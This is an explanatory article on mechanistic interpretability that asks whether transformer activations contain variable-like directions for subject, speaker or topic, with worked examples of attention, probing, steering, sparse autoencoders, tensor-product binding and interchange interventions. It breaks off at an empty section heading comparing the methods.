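# Subject, Speaker and Topic as Approximate Variables in Transformer Activations

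## How a transformer carries information from word to word

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and computes the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. An English speaker would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with the subject, "keys", and not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Language models usually get this right too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested pythia-1b, a small open model, on pairs of such unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model favored the correct verb for both sentences in 94.8% of pairs.

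A programmer with the same task would write instructions to find the subject, store it in a variable, and look it up when it was time to produce the verb. A transformer instead has weights, large tables of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, ask whether anything in a transformer functions like a variable that holds, for example, the subject of a sentence, the speaker, or the topic.

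### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-70m, a smaller relative of pythia-1b, in which "uphold" is a single token but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". "The keys to the cabinet" is five tokens. Counting from 0, "keys" is at position 1 and "cabinet" is at position 4. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 2,048 in pythia-1b.

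From here on the model keeps one vector per position and revises it in a series of steps called layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both change the stream by adding to it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP

Here x(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l. In many models the MLP works on the sum that attention has just produced, while in the Pythia family attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same x(l). In both cases they add to the vector without overwriting it, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus every contribution from earlier layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it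 does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. What one layer adds remains until another layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

The equation leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer uses it. This omission matters little for most purposes. A bigger caveat is that some newer designs replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), do not directly transfer to these designs.

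### How attention and the MLP divide the work

Attention is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value (this "key" has nothing to do with cabinets). The dot product of the query at position j with the key at position i gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights a(j,i) that are positive and add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at position j

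W · [a(j,0)·v(0) + a(j,1)·v(1) + … + a(j,j)·v(j)]

where v(i) is the value at position i and W is one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the head settles two things separately: the weights fix where information comes from, and the value and output matrices fix which information travels and in what form it arrives.

The sum stops at j because each position in a left-to-right model receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector over "keys" is therefore the same whatever follows it. The model predicts the verb from the vector over "cabinet", so any information about "keys" that is relevant to the verb has to reach that vector.

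The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the neurons, 8,192 per layer in pythia-1b), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These products are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

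### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a vector v of length one in the space of possible activations. A layer writes to it by adding a multiple of v to the stream x, which becomes x + a·v. A later layer reads it by taking the dot product x · v, a single number that measures how far x extends along v. When two directions are perpendicular, writing to one does not change the reading along the other.

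A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a network can use this to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, since raising one feature slightly shifts the reading on another. A feature's direction also need not line up with any single entry of the vector, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

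One number is enough to distinguish singular from plural. Other information needs a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that combine a few directions. *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Layers write information into this subspace, and later layers read it.

The hypothesis that models represent features as directions holds for some features and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence for it from gender, sentiment and the latitude of places, and evidence against it from the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. They conclude that researchers can test such a claim only if they specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

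### The keys to the cabinet in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had just three entries at each position. The first holds the grammatical number of the noun at that position, positive for plural and negative for singular. The second is 1 if the word is the subject. The third holds the grammatical number that the upcoming verb should have.

| Position | Noun number | Subject mark | Verb number |
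|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "keys" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, "cabinet", before attention | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, "cabinet", after attention | −2 | 0 | 1.6 |

An attention head makes the change between the last two rows. Its query at position 4 matches the subject mark, so "keys" receives a weight of 0.9, and we assign the other 0.1 to "cabinet" itself. The value reads the first entry of each word's vector, and the output matrix writes the weighted sum, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, to the third entry at position 4. If the stored vectors for "are" and "is" are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), their dot products with the vector at position 4 are 1.6 and −1.6. Softmax turns this gap of 3.2 into a probability ratio of e^3.2, so "are" is about 25 times as probable as "is". If "keys" were "key", the head would write −2, and "is" would be about 55 times as probable as "are".

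The first entry at position 4 is still −2 after these steps. The same vector can encode both that "cabinet" is singular and that a plural verb should follow, because the two facts lie along different directions. This toy example is simplified in that the subject is marked from the start. How a real model identifies the subject is a much harder question.

In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues traced a plural signal through ten neurons at the subject's position, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last position that affect the verb. They narrowed the head's part to one of 256 dimensions. They do not consider this the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition's position also carry part of the signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found the step that reads the number signal in Google's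 Gemma 2B. One neuron's dot product with an attention head's output is positive after plural subjects, which promotes "are", and negative after singular subjects, which promotes "is".

### Five tools for finding a direction

A linear probe is a classifier trained to recover a property from activations. For grammatical number, it learns a vector w and a constant b such that w · x + b is positive when the subject is plural. A high score can mean that the property is decodable at that place, but a probe can also score well by memorizing which words are which. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which words carry random labels. Even when the property is decodable, a high score doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the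 features a probe relied on and those that drove the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and found that the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features common to both flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. A low score, in turn, doesn't prove that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white stones scored only 62–75%, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" scored 99%.

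The difference of means, which needs no training, is the average activation over many plural examples minus the average over many singular ones. In the toy example, "keys" minus "key" at position 1 is (4, 0, 0), which is exactly the number direction. With real data, the result also contains whatever else separates the two sets of examples. One plural feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m responds mainly to nouns for people and organizations, so a list with many words like "teachers" and "children" would mix that feature into the result. Such differences may also fail to carry over to new words. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies of the type "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

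Patching means running the model on two inputs, copying an activation from one run into the other, and observing how the output changes. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched the residual stream in Gemma 2B, the subject noun's position mattered in the early layers and the last position mattered in the later ones, with the switch occurring at the attention heads of layer 13. Yao and colleagues used patching to measure the contribution of the 18 neurons and one attention head they had identified. Before the patch, the model's log-odds in favor of the original verb averaged +3.48. Changing the noun's number in the input lowered them to −3.48, and patching the neurons and the head lowered them to −2.29, 83% of the way. Patching shows that a location carries something the output depends on, but it does not show what, because the copied activation includes everything that differed between the two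 inputs. Interchange interventions therefore copy only the part of the activation suspected of carrying the variable.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, x + α·v, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction along which the head's output varied most over English sentences and added it while the model processed Spanish ones. This turned singular verbs plural, subtracting the direction did the reverse, and the top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This is good evidence that the direction can control the verb, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". Without intervention, the feature followed the number of the noun inside the clause,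 and the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject at all. Strong steering can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. When Anthropic's researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction that steers a behavior may not be the model's only representation of it.

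The sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any labels. It is a second, small network that takes an activation h and encodes it as a much longer list z in which only a few entries are not zero, then rebuilds h from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in h. The method can find features that nobody thought to look for. But a good reconstruction does not show that the features are the model's own units, because Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders captured about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia-70m as in the trained one. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found pairs of plural features that behaved almost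 identically, and they suspect that the method had split single features. The method failed on queries and keys. Removing a feature from the query of one important head at least halved the link between subject and verb for 11.04% of features, while removing a random direction did so for 11.62% of directions. Autoencoders may not be worth the added complexity even for plain decoding, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which their features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

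### A program without variable names

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the instructions, the activations to memory, and a feature direction to a variable. The engineer has no variable names and must first work out how to divide the memory into variables, then what each one stands for.

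The analogy is already imperfect in the cabinet example. The third entry of the toy vector holds "plural" rather than "keys", and it would hold the same value after "The dogs near the cabinet". At best it corresponds to a line like "subject_number = plural", and even that overstates its role if the entry only records that some plural noun appeared earlier in the sentence, whatever that noun's role. A real variable for the subject would have to hold whichever noun fills that role, and change when another noun takes over. The program has no line that reads "subject = keys", so it remains to be explained what, if anything, serves that purpose.

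## What a variable is, and what would make a direction one

In a program, a variable for the subject of a sentence could look like this:

```
subject = "keys"
print(subject)
subject = "dogs"
print(subject)
```

The variable is named `subject`, and at any moment it has a value. The first line sets the value to "keys", the second prints it without erasing it, and the third replaces it with "dogs", which the last line prints. The print instruction is the same both times. A programmer can write it without knowing which word the variable will hold, and it also works for "cabinet" or a word the programmer has never seen.

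In a compiled program, a variable is just a place in memory that instructions write to and read from, so a transformer could have a variable in this sense without anything being labeled "subject".

### Dividing memory into units

A statement like y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are, and Olah points out that they get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them. The number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the size of the memory, so a reverse engineer can't study them all. The memory has to be divided into variables, because a few hundred variables can be studied one by one. Olah argues that understanding a network likewise depends on splitting its activations into parts that make sense on their own.

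Computer hardware makes the split easier. Processors operate on whole bytes, so most bytes hold one thing. Olah sees a counterpart in MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and for years many researchers took this as a reason to look for other units, such as sparse autoencoder features.

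Several groups reopened the question in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate units. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

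Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many of them on each token to be readable as a whole. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

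Even if neurons were clean, we would still not know how to divide the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron writes along one direction, adding its activation times a fixed vector to the stream. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so these directions must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream for this reason, though not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as mixtures of features, and add that even perfect features would interfere when layers write them to the stream and read them from it.

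This debate does not fully settle how a model represents the subject of a sentence. Even if a neuron responds only to John, a later layer can't determine from its activation whether John is the subject, the object or the person speaking.

### The strong feature hypothesis and its critics

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that a long enough list of directions, each with one meaning people can understand, would describe everything a network computes. Its critics mostly accept that many such directions exist, but they doubt that the list could ever be complete or that it would be the right description.

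Ordinary programs give one reason for doubt. A loop that runs ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who collected the inputs that make it large would find no pattern, because its meaning lies in its role in the loop. A list of features can also divide the memory into the wrong parts. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with three directions for color and three for shape. A large sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". All nine would have clear meanings, but the list would hide the two variables, color and shape.

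The most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it stores a piece of information when it doesn't. A chess program that searches ahead may prefer one move to another without storing the reason anywhere in memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A language model could likewise choose the right verb form by combining many small rules about nearby nouns, prepositions and commas, without recording which noun is the subject. Correct grammar alone is therefore not evidence that the model has a subject variable.

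Even where a direction exists, it may not behave like a quantity that one can scale and add. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced a different behavior when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behavior but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Because Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave strangely, they don't show that the directions a model itself produces do the same. Hewitt replies that no one has given a good account of which directions count as natural, and grants that some directions may be linear in some contexts. At a minimum, the experiments mean one has to check how a direction behaves at each strength and in each combination.

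### Flags, values, roles and addresses

Researchers use "a direction for X" to mean at least four different things. They are easiest to tell apart in a short text: "Alice is tall. Bob is short. Alice saw Bob near the gates."

| Kind | Example in this text | What changing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "A plural noun is present" | Change whether the model acts as if the text contained a plural noun |
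| Value | "This person is tall", at Alice | Change Alice's height and not Bob's |
| Role | "This word is the subject", at the second "Alice" | Change who saw whom, but nobody's height |
| Address | "Look at the second person" | Make a later step retrieve facts about Alice instead of Bob |

A probe can confuse "someone tall is present" with "this person is tall" if every training text mentions exactly one person. Both are then true of the same texts, so no classifier can learn the difference. Texts that mention two people are enough to separate them. "Alice is tall and Bob is short" and "Alice is short and Bob is tall" both mention Alice, Bob, tall and short, but they differ in who is tall.

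A variable for the subject has to represent the role "subject" and hold a value that identifies who the subject is, such as Alice. The value can be an address. Programs often store an item's location and fetch the item when they need it, and a model could similarly store "the subject is at position 1" instead of copying the word itself.

### Why adding up the words is not enough

Suppose a network represents "Alice" as (2, 1) and "Bob" as (1, 3), and represents a sentence as the sum of its words. The verb contributes the same amount in either order, so we can leave it out. "Alice saw Bob" is then (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4), and "Bob saw Alice" is (1, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 4). Because the sums are the same, no later step can recover who saw whom.

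A transformer keeps a separate vector at each position, so this problem doesn't arise until an attention head combines both names at one position. A head that gives each name a weight of 0.5 adds W · [0.5·v(Alice) + 0.5·v(Bob)] to the stream. This sum is again the same for both sentences unless the values v already differ by role.

Long before transformers, philosophers and psychologists argued over whether neural networks could solve this problem. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* contrasted the neural network theories of the time with "classical" theories of mind, in which thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. On the classical view, this is because the two thoughts have the same parts in different roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network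 isn't guaranteed to have this ability unless it merely implements a classical system.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a reply to this argument. Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Alice saw Bob", Alice fills the subject role and Bob fills the object role. Each role has a vector r, and each filler has a vector f. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r. The resulting grid of numbers is the tensor product f ⊗ r, and the network represents the whole sentence as the sum of these grids.

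In this example, the subject vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the object vector is (0.8, −0.6). They are perpendicular and have length one. In the table below, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

| | "Alice saw Bob" | "Bob saw Alice" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's filler ⊗ subject | [1.2, 1.6; 0.6, 0.8] | [0.6, 0.8; 1.8, 2.4] |
| Object's filler ⊗ object | [0.8, −0.6; 2.4, −1.8] | [1.6, −1.2; 0.8, −0.6] |
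| Sum | [2.0, 1.0; 3.0, −1.0] | [2.2, −0.4; 2.6, 1.8] |

The sums now differ. We can read the subject of the first sentence by taking the dot product of each row of its sum with the subject vector. The first row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is Alice's vector. The object vector gives (1, 3), which is Bob's. The same calculations for the second sentence give Bob as the subject and Alice as the object.

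The four numbers in a grid could be four entries of a residual stream vector. No entry belongs to the subject alone, but the grids that the subject role can produce with different fillers form a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space, and this subspace is a slot for the subject. To change the subject from Alice to Bob, a layer has to subtract Alice's product and add Bob's, which leaves the reading for the object at (1, 3). If the layer only adds Bob's product, the reading for the subject becomes (3, 4), a blend of the two names. Assigning a new value to a variable in a program replaces the old value automatically, but a layer can only add to the stream, so it has to take the extra step of cancelling the old value.

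An attention head can do this kind of binding because multiplying a filler by a fixed role vector is a linear operation, which the head's output matrix can perform. One head could find the subject and write it to one subspace while another finds the object and writes it to a second.

Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives two conditions for recovering every filler exactly: each role must have only one filler, and no role vector may be a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors need not be perpendicular, but a two-dimensional role space has room for only two independent ones. A third role, such as the recipient in "Alice gave Bob a key", would be a weighted sum of the other two, so the fillers would partly mix when read out. The grid also grows with each added role. With ten independent roles, the 2,048 dimensions of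 pythia-1b would leave about 200 for each filler, even if the model stored nothing else.

Smolensky's method shows that a network *could* bind fillers to roles, but not that a given network does, or that it uses the roles a linguist would choose. One of Smolensky's examples describes a string by each letter's neighbors instead of its position, and this description is the same for "aaa" and "aaaa". A language model might have a slot for "the first person mentioned", which would hold the subject in "Alice saw Bob" but not in "Behind Alice stood Bob", where the subject is Bob.

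To make a related point about new fillers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0100 copied as 0100 and 1010 copied as 1010 expect 1111 to be copied as 1111, but the networks tended to output 1110 because the last output unit had never had to be 1 during training. They had learned what to do with each digit separately and had no rule of the form "output = input". Marcus concluded that human thought needs operations over variables, which apply to any value. The argument is strong against the networks Marcus tested. Attention differs because a head applies the same value and output matrices at every position, so it can copy any token whose vector those matrices preserve.

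### Five tests for a variable

The comparison with programs and the problem of binding suggest five tests for a direction or subspace.

1. It works for any filler, including words that the researcher did not use to find it.
2. The model writes to it when something fills the role, and not whenever a certain word appears.
3. Later computation reads it.
4. Swapping its value changes the model's behavior as reassigning the variable would, and leaves the rest alone.
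5. When the role passes to something else, the new value replaces the old one.

A successful linear probe satisfies none of the five by itself. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of a vision model in which the layer just before a dog-head detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer can combine these into an accurate "dog detector" although the network has not yet combined them.

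A thermometer's reading can take any value within its range, changes when the temperature changes, and keeps no trace of the old value, so it does well on the first, second and fifth tests. But if nothing in the room responds to the thermometer, moving the needle by hand has no further effect, and the reading fails the third and fourth tests. It passes both when the same thermometer is connected to a heating system, because warming the sensor with a hand turns the heating off. The two cases differ only in what the reading affects, so recording activations more precisely cannot replace experiments that change them.

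A word's own embedding, the vector the lookup table supplies for it, fails as a subject variable for a different reason. Later layers read the vector for "keys", and replacing it with the vector for "dogs" changes the output a great deal. But the model uses the same vector in "The keys near the cabinet" and "The cabinet near the keys", although "keys" is the subject only in the first. The embedding also stays the same when the next sentence has a new subject. It identifies the word but not the word's role. Swapping it is the same as editing the text, so the effect of the swap is not evidence of a subject variable.

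The hardest case is a subspace that works for ten names and no others. It may consist of ten flags, such as "Alice is the subject" and "Bob is the subject", each with its own connections to the output. If a test uses only those ten names, the flags behave exactly like a variable. The number of flags grows with the vocabulary, and a separate unit for every word in every role would require 100,000 units for 50,000 words and two roles. But a limited range doesn't rule out a variable, since programs have variables that accept only a fixed set of values, such as the days of the week. It is also possible that the subspace captures only part of a larger slot that handles every name, because it was fitted to only ten. Refitting it with more names and testing it on names left out of the fitting can distinguish these possibilities.

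### How a variable can be approximate

Few directions in a language model are likely to pass all five tests perfectly. An approximate variable passes only some of them, or passes them only partly or in some contexts. Each kind of failure needs a different check.

An approximate variable may hold graded values. After "Alice met Anna. She", a program variable for the person under discussion would hold either "Alice" or "Anna", but an approximate one may hold some of each. The verb number of 1.6 in the toy example with the keys and the cabinet was a slight blend of this kind. A blend can be a sensible way to handle ambiguity, since the next words may settle which person is meant. It can also be left over from a value that the model failed to erase. Testing the model on texts in which the role clearly passes from one person to another can distinguish these two cases.

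A slot may work only for some fillers, such as common names or single-token nouns, or only in some contexts. For example, it could track the subject in short sentences but not when a long clause separates subject and verb, or in English but not in Japanese. An average score over many sentences hides these limits. A slot that always works in half of the constructions can have the same average as one that works half the time in all of them, but a researcher could predict failures only for the first.

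The model may also keep several partial copies, at different positions or layers. Suppose two copies of the subject's number each contribute 0.8 to the toy example's verb entry, for a total of 1.6, which makes "are" about 25 times as probable as "is". Flipping one copy gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which makes the two verbs equally likely. Flipping both gives −1.6, which makes "is" about 25 times as probable as "are". A researcher who knows of only one copy would see the preference disappear without reversing, and might wrongly conclude that the direction is only loosely related to the subject. Compiled programs also keep temporary copies of a variable in the processor's registers, but the compiler ensures they agree whenever it matters. In a transformer, one copy can change while another keeps the old value.

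## Testing for a variable by swapping its value

Strings of nested brackets make it easy to compare what a probe can read with what a model uses, because we can compute the relevant variables exactly. After "([{", for example, three brackets are open and the next closing bracket must be "}". In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 kinds of bracket. Even when a closing bracket came ten or more positions after its opening bracket, the models predicted it correctly at least 98.2% of the time.

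### Decodable but unnecessary

Sharma and colleagues looked for three variables. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through "([{}])". Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket can come next.

Probes could read all three variables from the residual stream. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, the distance probe's correlated with the true distance at 0.35, and the probe for the top of the stack made no errors. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the depth and distance probes relied on. Removing depth did not lower accuracy on four harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing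 eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But masking the attention link from each closing bracket to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for masking a random link.

The model does use depth or distance at some point in its computation. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys instead, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions are probably unnecessary after the final layer, where the probes read the stream, because attention has already found the bracket by then.

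Sharma and colleagues also ran a small pilot on subject-verb agreement. They trained the same kind of model on sentences with one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns were singular or plural at random. The model chose the right verb form more than 99% of the time, and a probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, masking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject cut the model's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, so the model failed only when they masked the link in both layers. They don't report removing the probes' directions in this pilot, so it is better evidence that the model needed the link than that it didn't need a decodable variable.

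Decodability can also be low where influence is high. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same positions, but patching them had no effect.

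Masking a link or removing a direction shows that the model depends on something, but not which value it holds. Testing for the value requires giving the suspected variable a different one and predicting what the model will do.

### A swap, step by step

The prediction comes from an algorithm that the researcher writes down. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. Researchers usually check this with an interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from two-digit addition.

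1. Write an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here the variable is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the carry to the two tens digits.
2. Choose a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47. The carry is 1 for the base and 0 for the source.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the source's carry. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the output is 32 instead of 42.
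4. Run the network on both inputs. Copy only the component that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the two outputs. If the network also outputs 32, the swap supports the hypothesis.

The example is well chosen because 32 isn't the answer to either problem. Swapping a component that did nothing would leave the network's output at 42, and swapping one that carried the source's whole answer would change it to 77.

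For the number of a subject, the component may be a single direction u. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, use this formula for the swap:

h' = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

The part in parentheses is the difference between the two readings along u. Adding that much of u to the base vector gives it the source's reading and leaves its components perpendicular to u unchanged.

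Suppose the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The keys to the cabinet". We use vectors with only two entries. The suspected number direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), where positive means plural, and the perpendicular direction w = (0.8, −0.6) distinguishes people from things.

| Vector at the subject noun | Entries | Reading along u | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "author" | (2, −4) | −2 | 4 |
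| Source, "keys" | (1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| Base after the swap | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 |

The readings along u differ by 3 − (−2) = 5, so the new vector is (2, −4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 0). It now represents a plural person, much as the word "authors" would. An algorithm that stores the subject's number and uses it to choose the verb would switch from "is" to "are", and the network should do the same. Patching the whole vector would also have changed the reading along w to −1.

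For a subspace, the same operation applies to several perpendicular directions at once. Unlike steering, swapping uses a value the model produced on another input.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* summarizes many such swaps:

IIA = (pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the base and the source have the same carry in half of them, a swap that does nothing will get that half right. For an agreement task, Arora and colleagues pair "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators". Swapping the subject's number and swapping the subject itself should both produce "are", so a high score can't show which of the two the component holds.

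Under the five tests, a successful swap is evidence that later computation reads the component and that changing it acts like reassignment. If the words in the tested pairs are new, it also supports the claim that the variable works for any filler. It gives little evidence about how the value got there, or whether the model replaces it when a different filler takes the role.

### Learning which component to swap

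Swapping individual neurons can miss a variable that is present. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its first neuron equals 0.94p − 0.34q, its second equals 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, an algorithm with a separate variable for p should output "true" when p takes its source value. But if we change only the first neuron to its source value, 0.60, the second stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

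However, the two neurons are p and q after a 20-degree rotation. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network does contain the variable, but it is spread across both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation for a larger network. It multiplies the base and source activations by a matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R to minimize

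loss(R) = −Σ log p(the algorithm's answer, after the swap)

where the sum runs over the training pairs. Only R changes. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, and the researcher chooses the layer, the position and k beforehand. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the effect of the swap on the output.

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that computed whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. DAS found subspaces for these two variables with up to 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%.

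Their second case was BERT, an older Google language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. The algorithm had one variable for this relation between the words, called lexical entailment, and another for whether the sentences contained "not", which reverses the answer. DAS again found a match with 100% accuracy.

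Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for lexical entailment, to see if part of it held just the identity of the first word. Swaps of this part matched the corresponding algorithm up to 98% of the time. The subspace held the identities of both words, from which later layers could compute the relation, rather than a single variable for the relation. Swapping the whole subspace had the right effect because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them. The matching variable in the first network did not divide into parts in this way, as the same check scored 51%, about chance.

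A subspace for the subject's number needs the same check, because it might encode the word "authors", with later layers computing the number from that word. A high score therefore supports the algorithm only at the level of detail that the swaps tested, and a more detailed algorithm may fit just as well.

### How the methods compare

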